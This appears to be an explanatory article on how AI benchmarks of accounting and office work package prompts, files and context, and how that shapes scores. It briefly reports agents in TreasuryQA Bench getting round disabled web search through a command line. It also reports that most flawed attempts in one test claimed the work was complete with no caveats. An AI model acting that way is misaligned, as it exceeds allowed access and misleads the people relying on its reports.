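# Testing AI on accounting and clerical work: the effect of supplying the documents and instructions in advance

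## What office work involves and what a test of it can leave out

Tests of AI on accounting and clerical work give a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, office tasks such as checking a company's books against its bank statement. In many of these tests, researchers select the instructions, files and background in advance and supply them with the task. Employees rarely get this help. A clerk doing the same job may have to find the documents, decide which of two conflicting ones to use, and rely on knowledge that nobody wrote down. When a test supplies this material, its score doesn't measure how well the model would do those parts of the job.

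### What bookkeepers, accountants and clerks do

The United States has about 1.6 million bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks. They enter transactions, assign each one to an account, produce reports and look for differences in the records (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*). Some bookkeepers keep all of an organisation's books, while accounting clerks tend to work for larger companies and handle one kind of item, such as suppliers' bills. There are almost as many accountants and auditors, who typically have a bachelor's degree (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Accountants and Auditors*). The country's 2.6 million or so general office clerks file documents, answer email, process bills and enter data, and their duties often change from day to day (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *General Office Clerks*).

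Nearly every figure in the books starts from a source document, such as an invoice, contract, bank statement or receipt. The IRS, the US tax authority, advises businesses in *What kind of records should I keep* to keep these documents because they support the entries, and warns that it may take several of them to prove a single purchase. Clerks record each transaction in a journal. Transferring the journal totals to a ledger, which sorts them by account, is called posting. Every entry has two equal sides, a debit and a credit. For an unpaid bill, the clerk debits an expense account and credits accounts payable, the account for what the company owes its suppliers.

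Reconciling means comparing two records of the same thing, such as the cash balance in the ledger and the one on the bank statement, and explaining or correcting every difference. Auditing clerks may fix small errors themselves but typically take major discrepancies to an accountant or auditor, so even junior staff have to judge how serious a discrepancy is.

Timing causes more trouble than arithmetic. Under accrual accounting, an expense belongs to the period in which the organisation incurs it, regardless of when it pays. Indiana University's *Overview of Accrual Accounting* gives the example of a department that pays $1,200,000 on 1 January for a year's rent and records an expense of $100,000 in each of the twelve months. An accountant would track this in a schedule, a supporting table for a balance in the ledger, which would show $900,000 of unused rent at the end of March. In the opposite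 case, the accountant uses an expense accrual to record the cost of goods or services that the organisation has received but not yet paid for, and perhaps not yet been billed for.

Much of this work happens during the month-end close, when a company checks, corrects and finalises its accounts for the month. Staff reconcile accounts, post accruals, collect evidence for each balance and investigate figures that differ from the budget or from earlier periods. They do this in the first days of the next month, while bills for the old month are still arriving. Indiana University, for instance, typically posts a month's accruals on the tenth day of the following month.

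A piece of accounting or clerical work has roughly six stages. The worker learns what is wanted, finds the records, reads them, decides how to treat them in the accounts, produces the result, and notices things that nobody asked about. People go back and forth between these stages. They learn much of the job by doing it, often next to an experienced colleague. Some of what they learn is tacit knowledge, which experienced staff use but have not written down, such as a company's habits or which manager's opinion matters.

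### Agents, harnesses and benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of grading, which lets researchers compare models. In the simplest kind, the model receives a question and gives one reply. Office work usually takes more than that, so recent benchmarks test agents, which are language models that work in repeated steps with tools such as file search, spreadsheets and code. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, feeds back results and sets its limits. When the model requests a file, the harness opens it and returns the contents, and the model chooses its next step. A test of an agent therefore measures the model and harness together, as the AI company Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

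*Work Agents*, a survey of the field by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), uses the term "work openness" for what pre-packaged context changes. The term describes how much of the relevant information, objects and rules the task specifies in advance, and how much the agent must discover and interpret as it goes.

### A late legal bill at four levels of help

Suppose a company is closing its books for March. On 9 April, an invoice for $18,400 arrives from its law firm, covering $14,200 of work done in March and $4,200 done in April. Each expense belongs to the month when the lawyers did the work, regardless of the invoice date. The University of Alabama's *Accrued Expenses* (2026) sets the same rule for the university's staff. The accountant therefore makes an entry dated 31 March, debiting legal expense and crediting accounts payable by $14,200. The University of Colorado applies the same method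 in an example where copy paper arrives before the year ends and the invoice arrives after. When the full invoice goes into the books in April, the accountant reverses the March entry so that the company doesn't count the $14,200 twice.

An author who wants to turn this bill into a test can give the model more or less help.

| Level | What the model starts with | Stages left to the model |
|---|---|---|
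| 1 | The figures, in the prompt | Deciding the treatment, producing the result |
| 2 | The right files, as attachments | Reading, deciding, producing |
| 3 | A company drive with the files somewhere in it | Finding, reading, deciding, producing, noticing |
| 4 | The same drive, but only a colleague knows one of the facts | The same as level 3, plus learning from people what the files lack |

At level 1 the prompt gives both amounts, the dates of the work and the smallest sum for which the company makes an accrual. The model only has to write the March entry. This textbook exercise is a reasonable way to test whether a model knows the rule, but whoever wrote the prompt has already done the clerk's work of reading the invoice, noticing that the job ran past the end of the month, and splitting the total.

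With the files attached (level 2), the model has to do that itself. It gets the invoice, the company's accrual policy and the March ledger, and it must find the dates of the work among the individual charges, because the first page shows only a single total. The selection of files is still a large hint. Including an accrual policy with an April invoice more or less reveals that part of the bill belongs to March, and a model given three files has little reason to look for a fourth.

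At level 3 the request may be only "please book the March legal accrual", and the files needed are among thousands of others. These tests are often set in a "world", a simulated company with its own accounts, files and software. In this example, the drive holds two versions of the accrual policy. Under the old version, which has a threshold of $20,000, the company would not accrue this bill, but the current threshold is $5,000. The model has to find the policy and establish which version applies.

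Real organizations can have rules that general accounting knowledge would not predict. The University of Alabama, whose financial year ends on 30 September, normally accrues items of $5,000 or more, but raises the threshold to $25,000 after 15 October and to $1,000,000 in December. A $14,200 bill for September work would therefore qualify in early October but not two weeks later. Alabama also tells departments to enter the date of the work as the "invoice date" in its expense software, even if the invoice has a later date. A newcomer who entered the date on the invoice could put the cost in the wrong year. These rules are written down, but a newcomer would have to find the right page.

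A model with access to the drive can also find problems outside the task it was given. Suppose that the law firm's new invoice has different bank details from the one it sent in February, which can be a sign of fraud. The change doesn't affect the accrual, but a good clerk would tell someone before the company paid. At level 2 no model could catch this, because the February invoice isn't needed to work out the accrual and the task's author had no reason to attach it.

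Now suppose the company's in-house lawyer and the law firm have agreed by telephone to take $3,000 off the bill for the March work, but nobody has put this in writing. The correct accrual is $11,200, while every document in the drive supports $14,200. This is level 4, and a more thorough search does not help. The model has to suspect that the amount may not be final and ask the person who would know.

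Finance departments expect to ask other people for information. Ohio University (2026) tells its staff to chase suppliers who have not yet billed and to be ready with information if Finance requests it. *Accruals* (2023), from the US research laboratory Berkeley Lab, requires that when a division requests an accrual, the paperwork identify who provided the information. Thomson Reuters' *Understanding Accruals in Legal Tracker* describes a software module that sends law firms' unbilled amounts to the client's finance department. A test at level 4 therefore needs a person, or a second model playing the colleague, for the model to ask. Without one, the graders can at least give credit to a model that reports the amount as unconfirmed.

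The wording of the request is a separate choice, and it determines how much the AI still has to work out about what is wanted. An author can attach exactly the right files and write only "can you sort this out before Friday?", or spell out every step but leave the files among many others in a drive.

### Why authors package the context

The usual reason is fair grading. If two competent accountants could reasonably answer a task differently, a wrong mark may reflect a flaw in the question rather than in the model. Anthropic advises authors to write tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and to make everything the grader checks clear from the task description, because ambiguity adds noise to the score. In the telephone discount example, a model that books $14,200 has followed every document it had, so marking it down is fair only if it could have found out about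 the discount.

A test that supplies files is also easier to repeat than one that relies on a real colleague to answer questions. Researchers run each task several times because a model may solve it in one run and fail it in the next, and they want to run it again when a new model comes out. The files stay the same each time, but a colleague might give a fuller answer the fifth time or leave the company before the next model is tested.

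Privacy also limits what a test can include. A company's real books can contain salaries, bank details and customers' names, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics lists keeping such records confidential among the duties of the people who handle them. Few companies would let researchers publish theirs. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of work from 44 occupations, excluded tasks that need access to personally identifiable information. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a test of month-end work, used invented companies. Inventing the companies also means that no model can have seen their documents in training, but the documents contain only what somebody thought to include.

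The effort of writing and grading tasks is another reason to keep them tidy. Experts who compared pieces of work for GDPval took more than an hour on average for each comparison, and a less tidy task is harder to grade. Each extra file in a drive is also another document that the task's writer must check for accidental contradictions.

Tests of office work mostly leave out finding information, noticing what needs attention and asking questions, as several researchers admit. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts provide the full context, whereas in real life it often takes effort to work out what the task is. They also exclude work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge or on communication between people. Benchek and colleagues removed 24 tasks in which the model should have refused or asked for clarification, and concede that staff accountants constantly have to know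 when to ask. In *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), Databricks, a data-software company, criticises GDPval for neglecting the search through large collections of documents. Its own test makes agents search nearly a century of US Treasury bulletins, which are public and so raise no privacy problem. But it uses only exact questions with one unambiguous answer each, so that a program can grade them, and therefore still doesn't test whether agents know when to ask for clarification.

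Fairness is a weaker reason for attaching the files than it first appears. Graders need to know the right answer, but the model does not need to be given the evidence. The late legal bill has a single correct entry at both level 1 and level 3. Even the telephone discount has one, provided that the in-house lawyer is available to answer and gives every model the same reply. Privacy and cost are stronger reasons for attaching the files.

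### Who builds the tests

AI laboratories build these tests partly to steer their own work. Anthropic, for example, describes evaluations as a source of metrics for its researchers to optimise against. Laboratories also publish comparisons with their rivals, and they benefit from tasks that suit their products and show steady progress. The results do not always favour the laboratory that built the test, however. The best model in OpenAI's published results for GDPval was Anthropic's.

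Sellers of training data have nearly the opposite interest. Mercor, the main builder of APEX-Accounting, supplies AI companies with professionals' work for use in training, so a test that current models fail also helps it market that work. Benchek and colleagues conclude that progress will come mainly from better models, and specifically from training in accounting. They may well be right, but their employer would hope for that conclusion, so their choice of tasks deserves a close look.

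Software firms involved in these tests tend to sell related products. Ramp, Mercor's partner, has its own accounting agent, although Benchek and colleagues did not test it. Databricks reports in *OfficeQA Pro* that agents do better when its own software has first converted the documents into a structured form. The finding is useful, and Databricks can also use it to sell that software.

University researchers usually have less commercial interest in the results, but they need publications, and a surprising failure makes a better paper than an unremarkable pass. They are also less likely to have access to a company's books or the money to hire dozens of accountants, so they have more reason to use public documents and ready-made files.

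## Deciding how much the prompt tells the model

The wording of the request in an office test can change a model's score by tens of percentage points, even when the files stay the same. GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, uses detailed prompts but also tried versions with much of the detail removed.

### What a GDPval prompt settles

GDPval has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of its 44 occupations. Each task pairs a request with the work an experienced professional produced in response. About two-thirds of the requests come with reference files, and the average is roughly two files per task. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded work that needs proprietary software or the tacit knowledge or communication mentioned earlier, so no task requires a model to post an entry in a company's own accounting system or get a fact from a colleague.

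OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks, five of them for accountants and auditors. In one, the model plays an auditor who has to check whether a bank has reported its financial-crime risk figures accurately. The prompt is about a page long and covers most of what an auditor would ask first.

| Question | What the prompt supplies | How an auditor would otherwise settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the figures? | One spreadsheet, with the relevant columns named | Find out who keeps them and request them |
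| How large a sample? | A 90% confidence level and a 10% tolerable error rate | Follow the firm's method or assess the risk |
| Which changes look suspicious? | Those above 20% from one quarter to the next | Choose a threshold and defend it |
| Where has there been trouble before? | A list of business units with past problems | Read last year's findings or ask a colleague |
| What should the result look like? | The file name, tabs and columns | Copy the team's usual layout |

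The model must still calculate the sample size, compute the changes and choose rows that together satisfy every condition, and it can get any of that wrong. But an auditor usually learns about past problems from an old file or from somebody who was there, whereas whoever wrote this task already knew about them and put them in the prompt. So even a test that excludes work based on tacit knowledge can contain a good deal of that knowledge in its instructions.

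The professionals who graded GDPval rated 89% of its tasks as well specified, meaning that the instructions were about as clear as they would expect at work, and only 8% as underspecified. Yet Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks often take effort to figure out. Their review process may explain part of the discrepancy. A reviewer from the same occupation had to confirm that a colleague could complete each task with the context provided, and reviewers sent tasks back until they met this standard. A vague email from a manager would probably have been sent back. The ratings therefore describe tasks that passed this review, which may not be typical of an accountant's work. The paper's estimate of the time that AI saves also excludes the time somebody spends writing such clear instructions.

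A prompt can also contain general advice that applies to any task. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a set of such instructions, including one to convert each finished document into images and look for text that had been cut off. The share of agents that inspected their work visually rose from 15% to 97%, and the model's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Anyone comparing two models, or two versions of a prompt, needs to keep such instructions the same.

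Scores on GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues' test, have risen quickly. When OpenAI released it in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional on 47.6% of the published tasks. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%. More recent results come from the *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, which uses a different scale. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gives models the 220 published tasks with a web browser and a command line, compares their work in blind pairs, and converts the results into chess-style Elo ratings. Claude Opus 4.8 led in June 2026 with a rating of 1890, which doesn't measure how often it matched a professional.

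OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) promised that later versions of GDPval would have more interactive tasks and more ambiguity. It gave the example of a lawyer who has to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right thing to write. Artificial Analysis was still using the original 220 tasks in 2026. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model that September, its results tables included other tests of professional work but not GDPval.

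### What happened when OpenAI shortened the prompts

Patwardhan and colleagues rewrote the GDPval prompts to omit where in the files to find particular data, how to approach the problem, and detailed expectations about format. The new prompts averaged 42% as many tokens (the fragments of text that language models process) as the originals. In the audit task, a shortened prompt might keep the request for a sample and the spreadsheet but omit the column letters, the sampling method and the tab names.

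GPT-5 then did the tasks from the short prompts, and human experts graded the results. Its work was worse, which the paper attributes mainly to the model's struggle to figure out the context. The paper gives the win rates only in a chart, and they don't match the published scores because the experiment used an earlier version of the task set.

The direction of the result is believable, but the experiment doesn't show which of the missing instructions mattered. Formatting errors were the main reason GPT-5 lost to professionals even with the full prompts. If removing the formatting instructions caused most of the drop in performance, the experiment shows little about whether GPT-5 could find data or choose a method by itself. The experiment also tested only GPT-5. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they failed to follow instructions, and a short prompt contains fewer instructions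 to break. Their performance might have dropped less than GPT-5's, or more.

Patwardhan and colleagues also do not specify which prompt the graders read. A grader with the long version would mark GPT-5 down for ignoring a layout it had not been asked to use, while one with the short version might accept any sensible layout. The same question applies to the professionals whose work was compared with GPT-5's, since having the full brief would give them an advantage over a model without it.

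### Deleting particular facts

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI made smaller and better-labelled cuts to tasks from three existing benchmarks. TheAgentCompany simulates a software company, with tasks in areas such as finance and human resources. MCP-Atlas tests whether models can choose and operate software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of code repairs. Only TheAgentCompany has much in common with clerical work, and the team used just 13 of its tasks.

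A language model first divided each prompt into four kinds of segment: the goal (what to produce), constraints (rules such as thresholds and deadlines), inputs (the files or systems to use) and context (jargon, business rules and references such as "the team"). The same model estimated how much an agent would need each segment and how easily the agent could guess it. Pu and colleagues then deleted one or two segments at a time, giving priority to those that were important and hard to guess, and had agents attempt each shortened prompt several times. They ended up with 285 shortened prompts.

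The table shows results for two of the five models tested. Each figure is the percentage of tasks that the model solved at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Benchmark | Full prompt | Facts deleted | Facts deleted, but the model can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | MCP-Atlas | 100 | 42 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2 | TheAgentCompany | 61.5 | 33.8 | 40.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | SWE-Bench Pro | 88 | 69 | 91 |
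| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | MCP-Atlas | 87 | 39 | 71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | TheAgentCompany | 53.8 | 29.4 | 35.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 96 | 79 | 79 |

These drops are probably larger than a typical deletion would cause, because Pu and colleagues chose the shortened prompts partly by how agents had performed on them. For MCP-Atlas, half of the final set consists of prompts on which every trial attempt had failed. This selection suits a test of whether models detect missing information, but it means the fall from 100% to 42% reflects the choice of prompts as well as the models' weakness.

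The starting scores are also inflated. The team admitted an MCP-Atlas task only if GPT-5.2 and two other models had each solved it at least once, so GPT-5.2 starts from 100%. Models don't solve the same tasks every time, so this score would probably drop on a second run even if nothing were deleted from the prompts. GPT-5.2 also had to solve each SWE-Bench Pro task for it to be included, yet its reported score there with the full prompts is 88%, which hints at how large the drop could be.

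The models' scores depended heavily on which kind of information was removed from the prompt. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 37% of the tasks that had lost a constraint and 41% of those that had lost an input, but 92% of those that had lost context. The context result is only weak evidence that a prompt can leave out the business background. All the models' scores in that category are multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests that it contains only a dozen prompts, and the TheAgentCompany set has none. The experiment therefore provides the least evidence about context, the kind of information closest to an accountant's tacit knowledge.

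Pu and colleagues also replaced facts with vague phrases, and found that this could be harder for agents than deleting the facts outright. An agent that reads "the file" often assumes it knows which file is meant and carries on, whereas it may notice the gap if the prompt mentions no file at all. A request for "the usual accrual schedule" could mislead a model in the same way, although it would be clear to an employee who had prepared last month's schedule.

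### Letting the model ask

For the last column of the table, Pu and colleagues gave the agent a tool to question a simulated user, a second language model that had the original prompt. The simulated user answered questions about the deleted facts and told the agent to use its best judgement about everything else.

On MCP-Atlas, asking questions made up more than half of the drop in score for both models in the table. On the office tasks from TheAgentCompany, it made up only about a quarter, although GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of its attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79%. Gemini 3 Pro asked in only 18% and gained 4.8 points, not much less than the other two. Gains differed more on SWE-Bench Pro, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of its attempts and gained nothing, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81% and gained 22 points.

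But GPT-5.2 also asked more questions than any other model and, on two of the three benchmarks, gained the least from each one. On MCP-Atlas it asked questions in 97% of attempts, though agents could reliably complete a fifth of the prompts there without the deleted facts. A model judge that reviewed the questions also found many badly put, most often because they combined several questions into one.

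The prompt can change how readily a model asks questions. Pu and colleagues added different notes about the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions and ran it 300 times on MCP-Atlas with each note. One note described the user as sitting with the model, ready to answer questions, and ended with an order not to guess. With that note, the model asked 266 questions and completed 65% of the checkpoints in its tasks. Another note described a busy executive whom the model should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. With that one, it asked 124 questions and completed 56%. Because such notes can affect the score, an author who includes a colleague in a test should decide deliberately how approachable the prompt makes that person sound.

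A real colleague would often be less useful than the simulated user, who was always available and had the complete answer. In the late legal bill example, the in-house lawyer might be on holiday, or might remember the $3,000 discount but not whether it applied to March or April. On the other hand, the models in this experiment are now about a year old. In its launch announcement for *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI describes a model that fills routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome. If nobody replies, it proceeds on reasonable assumptions but waits for input on decisions with serious consequences. That is close to what one would want from an accounts clerk, but OpenAI illustrates it with examples, and repeating the deletion experiment would provide better evidence.

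### The 24 tasks that APEX-Accounting dropped

The prompts in APEX-Accounting, the test of month-end work, give more detail than a one-line request but less than a GDPval brief. Benchek and colleagues modelled them on requests an accountant would receive on the job. The prompts make clear what final output the model should produce but leave out methods a competent accountant would know, and they name a file only when its name is unintuitive or unexpected. The model therefore has to choose the accounting treatment itself, a choice that GDPval's audit prompt mostly doesn't leave open.

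All 160 tasks have a definite answer, however, because the team removed the 24 that called for a refusal or a question. Such tasks are awkward to include in this test. The required output is always a message to the user, and in one of the two harnesses, the run ends as soon as the model replies without using a tool, so a question would count as its final answer. A model judge then checks that answer against a rubric, a list of separate pass-or-fail criteria, without seeing the steps that led to it.

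If the rubric for the legal bill lists the amount, the date and the two accounts, a model that stops to ask whether the $14,200 is final would fail every criterion and so get the same score as a model that gave up. Benchek and colleagues also required each criterion to cover one fact or judgement and to grade only what the prompt asks for. Giving credit for a question would fit poorly with that rule when the prompt asks only for a journal entry.

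Dropping the tasks that have no answer keeps the score easy to interpret, but it favours models that guess. If every remaining task has an answer, a model loses nothing by always giving one, and a laboratory that trains its models on similar tasks may teach them to do so. That would be a problem in an accounts department, where a wrong entry can go unnoticed until an audit.

An author who wants to keep such tasks can write criteria for grading the question the model asks. For the legal bill, the criteria might require the model to identify the amount as unconfirmed, address the in-house lawyer, and wait for a reply before posting a final entry. The test also needs near-identical tasks in which nothing is missing, such as the same bill with written confirmation of the price in the files. Otherwise a model could score well by asking about everything.

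### Complete briefs and near-perfect scores

Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (December 2026) is at the other extreme. Each of its 52 tasks gives the model a short brief and the files to edit. In the firm's example, the model must enter the June total in cell C5 of a spreadsheet and save the file. The model works in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, which it sees only as screenshots, and a program checks the saved file item by item.

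GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all score 98%. They lose most of their points on two tasks that involve following a drawn line, and Opus scores 100% on the other 50 tasks. When Artificial Analysis replaced the browser with tools for running code, the top models scored two or three points higher at a third to a half of the cost.

The brief about cell C5 is far shorter than GDPval's audit prompt, but it leaves the model no more to decide. A prompt's length is therefore a poor guide to how much help it contains. This is also true of OpenAI's shortened prompts, because the 42% figure is based on tokens, and a cut of that size could remove one important decision or ten trivial ones.

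The best model on APEX-Accounting, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria. The prompts may not explain the gap of some 40 points, because the two tests differ in nearly everything else. APEX-Accounting requires professional knowledge and an average of 7.5 files per task, uses different kinds of criteria, and tested an earlier set of models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) has a similar problem. It tried six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This suggests that a score of 98% doesn't mean a model can do an employee's work, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from the way people phrase requests at work.

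Artificial Analysis wanted to test whether agents can operate office software through a browser, so a complete brief was the right choice. The firm looked for ways to make the tasks harder, such as adjusting them until a model failed, but found none that fairly separated the best models on that skill. Withholding part of the brief would have lowered the scores, but the test would then have measured something else.

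Of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, 349 ended with a report that the work was done and no mention of any limitation. Misread values on the screen caused most of the losses, so the models may not have detected the errors. Still, a test that uses vaguer requests and relies on models to point out what is unclear or missing will have to check that they do.

### Measuring the effect on the same tasks

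Since comparisons between tests mix up too many differences, an author who wants to know how much the prompt contributes should run the same tasks twice, once with the full prompt and once with a reduced one. The model, harness, files, spending limit and grader stay the same. (An oracle condition, in which the model receives exactly the documents that contain the answer, does a similar job for file search.)

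In a hypothetical test of 100 tasks, the model passes 70 with the full prompt and 50 with the reduced prompt. To know how precise that difference is, the author also needs to know which tasks had different results under the two prompts.

| | Passes with reduced prompt | Fails with reduced prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes with full prompt | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Fails with full prompt | 5 | 25 | 30 |
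| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The 45 tasks that pass with both prompts and the 25 that fail with both don't affect the difference. Another 25 pass only with the full prompt and 5 pass only with the reduced one, so the effect is (25 − 5) ÷ 100, or 20 percentage points.

The standard error, which measures how far the result would typically vary with a different sample of tasks, also depends on those 30 tasks. Write b for the 25, c for the 5 and n for the number of tasks:

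standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n = √(30 − 4) ÷ 100 ≈ 0.051

The standard error is about 5.1 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 10 to 30 points. The author can be fairly sure that the full prompt helps, but not whether it helps a little or a lot. If the author had used a different set of 100 tasks for each prompt, with the same pass rates, the standard error would have been about 6.8 points and the interval about 7 to 33. Halving the width of the paired interval would take roughly four times as many tasks.

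The 5 tasks that pass only with the reduced prompt may have done so by chance, rather than because the missing information was a hindrance. Some results change between any two runs, and running the full prompt a second time shows how many. If 6 tasks pass only the first time and 5 only the second, a handful of changes in each direction is ordinary noise. Better still, the author can run every task several times with each prompt, take the difference in pass rate for each task, and calculate the standard error from those 100 differences.

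Several shortened versions of one task do not count as several tasks, because a model that can't do the original will probably fail most of them. Pu and colleagues, for example, made 85 shortened prompts from only 13 tasks in TheAgentCompany. With a set like this, the author should first average the results for each original task and then treat the 13 averages as the sample.

Reducing the prompt can also make some grading criteria unfair. For example, if the reduced prompt no longer asks for amounts in thousands, the model shouldn't lose points for not using them. But if the test's author drops that criterion for the reduced prompt alone, the two scores no longer measure the same thing. The simplest solution is to decide in advance which criteria are fair under both prompts and calculate both scores from only those.

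To learn which kind of help matters, the author has to remove one kind at a time, which OpenAI's experiment did not do. Even then, the result can mislead if two hints give the same information. If the prompt names March as the month to close and the attached file is called "March ledger", deleting the month from the prompt will change nothing, and the author may wrongly conclude that the model can work out the period without being told.

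A further run can combine the reduced prompt with a colleague who answers questions. If 62 of the 100 tasks now pass, the model has recovered 12 of the 20 lost points by asking questions. The full prompt is worth running with the colleague too, because a model may do better with someone to consult even when nothing is missing from the prompt.

### Telling missing help from an impossible task

A 20-point drop in score is evidence of a weakness in the model only if the tasks were still possible without the help. Before running the test, its author should therefore list each fact removed from the prompt and where the model could still find it.

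In the legal bill example, the prompt can leave out the $5,000 threshold for accruals because the model can find it in the current policy. It can also leave out the explanation that March work belongs in March, which the model should already know. The discount agreed by telephone is available only from the in-house lawyer, so removing it is fair if the test includes somebody to play that part. But if the original prompt told the model to use a project code that the author made up, and the code appears nowhere else, no accountant could supply it. Failing for lack of that code is not evidence of the model's ability or inability, so the author should either put the code back or give credit for asking for it.

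A deletion can also turn the task into a different one that still makes sense. If "accrue legal costs over $5,000" becomes "accrue legal costs", a model that includes a $900 bill has followed the new prompt but will fail against the old answer key. Pu and colleagues looked for such cases among tasks that agents always failed. When every attempt reached the same wrong result, they had a model judge whether the agents had correctly completed a different task. They removed 18 of 233 candidates from TheAgentCompany (about 8%) for this reason.

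Repeated failure without a fact doesn't by itself show that the fact was needed. Pu and colleagues classed a deleted fact as critical if agents failed every trial without it, and 146 of the 233 candidates qualified. But full success was rare on these tasks even with the complete prompts, and GPT-5.2 solved only 8 of the 13 originals in three attempts. Some of the 146 failures may therefore have had little to do with the missing fact. A simple check is to put the fact back and run the task again, because if the model still fails, the deletion wasn't the problem.

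The most convincing check is to have an accountant who has never seen the full prompt attempt the reduced version, with the same files and the same colleague to consult as the model. If the accountant reaches the expected answer, a model that fails has fallen short of what the job requires. If two accountants reach different answers and can both defend them, the author has to change either the prompt or the answer key. This takes hours of expensive accountant time, but the author can limit it to the tasks that the model passes with the full prompt and fails with the reduced one, of which there are 25 in the invented test.

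## Making the model find and read the source documents

Even with a complete prompt, a model may have to find the figures it needs and read them correctly. *OfficeQA Pro* tests this with 133 questions on 89,000 pages of US Treasury bulletins. *TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,435 scanned volumes of federal accounts, the oldest from 1793, which agents must reach through a cloud drive.

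### From a question to a usable figure

One of the 70 questions in TreasuryQA Bench asks how much the US states and territories had in the unemployment trust fund on 30 June 1945, excluding a separate account for railroad workers. The agent must reply with a single figure, to the cent, which takes five steps to find.

| Step | What the agent has to do | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Look through 1,435 files on the drive | Searching for words that appear only inside the scans |
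| Choice of file | Pick the annual statement for 1945 | Using another year, or figures that the Treasury later revised |
| Location | Find the Subtotal row of Table 12, on page 668 of 766 | Taking the Total row, which includes the railroad account |
| Reading | Read the balance from a poor scan | Mistaking one digit for another |
| Checking | Recalculate the balance from other figures in the table | Skipping the check, or ignoring its result |

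In the scan, the balance looks like $6,679,296,407.45, but the 6 in the thousands place is faint. The same table shows receipts of $9,010,689,947.62 and withdrawals of $2,331,391,540.17. Subtracting the withdrawals from the receipts gives $6,679,298,407.45, so the faint digit is an 8. Adding up the 51 individual balances gives the same answer, as does subtracting the railroad account from the total.

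Ten agents tried this question three times each. Of the 30 attempts, 11 gave the right figure and 16 gave the one with the 6. That mistake changes a balance of $6.7 billion by $2,000, which few auditors would worry about. But the same mistake four digits further left would change it by $20 million, and an agent that skips the check can't tell whether its mistake is small or large.

### Where the files are and how the agent searches them

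If the 1945 statement is attached, the agent doesn't have to search for files or choose between them, but it still has to find one row in 766 pages. Attaching only page 668 also removes most of the work of finding that row. Two quite different tests can therefore both be described as giving the model the document.

The next option is to put the documents in a local folder. *OfficeQA Pro* gave its agents the whole collection this way and let them run scripts over it. If the files contain readable text, an agent can search every page for a phrase with one command.

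A cloud drive is closer to what an office uses, but harder for an agent to work with. The agents in TreasuryQA Bench used a simulated copy of Dropbox, through the same connection that Dropbox offers to AI agents. Its search covers file names and text, but the scanned volumes had no searchable text, so the agents could search only by file name. One of its tools does not accept files above 5 megabytes, which excludes 582 of the volumes. To read a page, an agent had to pass a download link to Reducto, an outside service that converts scanned pages into text, and the links expired within 15 minutes.

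GPT-6.1 Sol's first attempt to read a document succeeded 97% of the time, while GLM 5.3 Flash's succeeded only 15% of the time. Misleading descriptions of two of Reducto's tools led to more than 1,700 refused requests. Such problems matter to a company that wants to know whether a product will work with its own drive, but they get in the way of a researcher studying whether a model can pick the right document. The researcher could avoid most of them by using a local folder.

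The author also has to block access to other sources of the answer. Tambi and colleagues switched off web search, but their agents could still reach the internet from a command line. In 13 attempts, an agent gave the right answer using figures from outside the drive, such as another copy of the volume. The team counted these attempts as failures.

File names can make a search trivial. The instructions in TreasuryQA Bench explain that each name contains the document type and year. Since the unemployment question gives the year, an agent can more or less guess which file it needs. Agents typically found a volume and passed it to the reader within a minute. This result is weak evidence of how they would do in a folder with names such as "scan0042" and "final version 3".

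Files can be easy to find even when the prompt doesn't name them. The prompts that Benchek and colleagues wrote for APEX-Accounting rarely name a file, but one of the files needed for a task on client cost advances is a workpaper with "client cost advance ledger 2024" in its name. Renaming the files in a copy of the drive and rerunning the same tasks could show how much the names help.

The search tool also matters. *OfficeQA Pro* compares keyword search with vector search, which converts passages and queries into lists of numbers and returns the passages closest in meaning to the query. The figures below are averages for three models working from the same text.

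| Search tool | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Keyword search | 50.4 |
| Vector search | 37.1 |
| Vector search, with each passage labelled | 44.3 |
| Keyword search and labelled vector search | 50.1 |

Vector search did badly because it cuts documents into short passages, and a passage from the middle of a table lacks the table's headings. Adding the document's name, date and section title to each passage recovered about half of the loss. Keyword search suits questions about a named line in an official table. It might do worse on a drive where one person writes "legal accrual" and another writes "unbilled lawyers' fees".

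### Clean text or scans

Databricks removed the hidden text from the PDFs in *OfficeQA Pro*, so agents had to extract the text themselves. It then repeated the test but gave agents the output of its own parser, a program that converts pages into text and tables. Scores rose by 6 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 11 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 20 for GPT-5.4. The average time per question fell from 23.6 minutes to 3.9.

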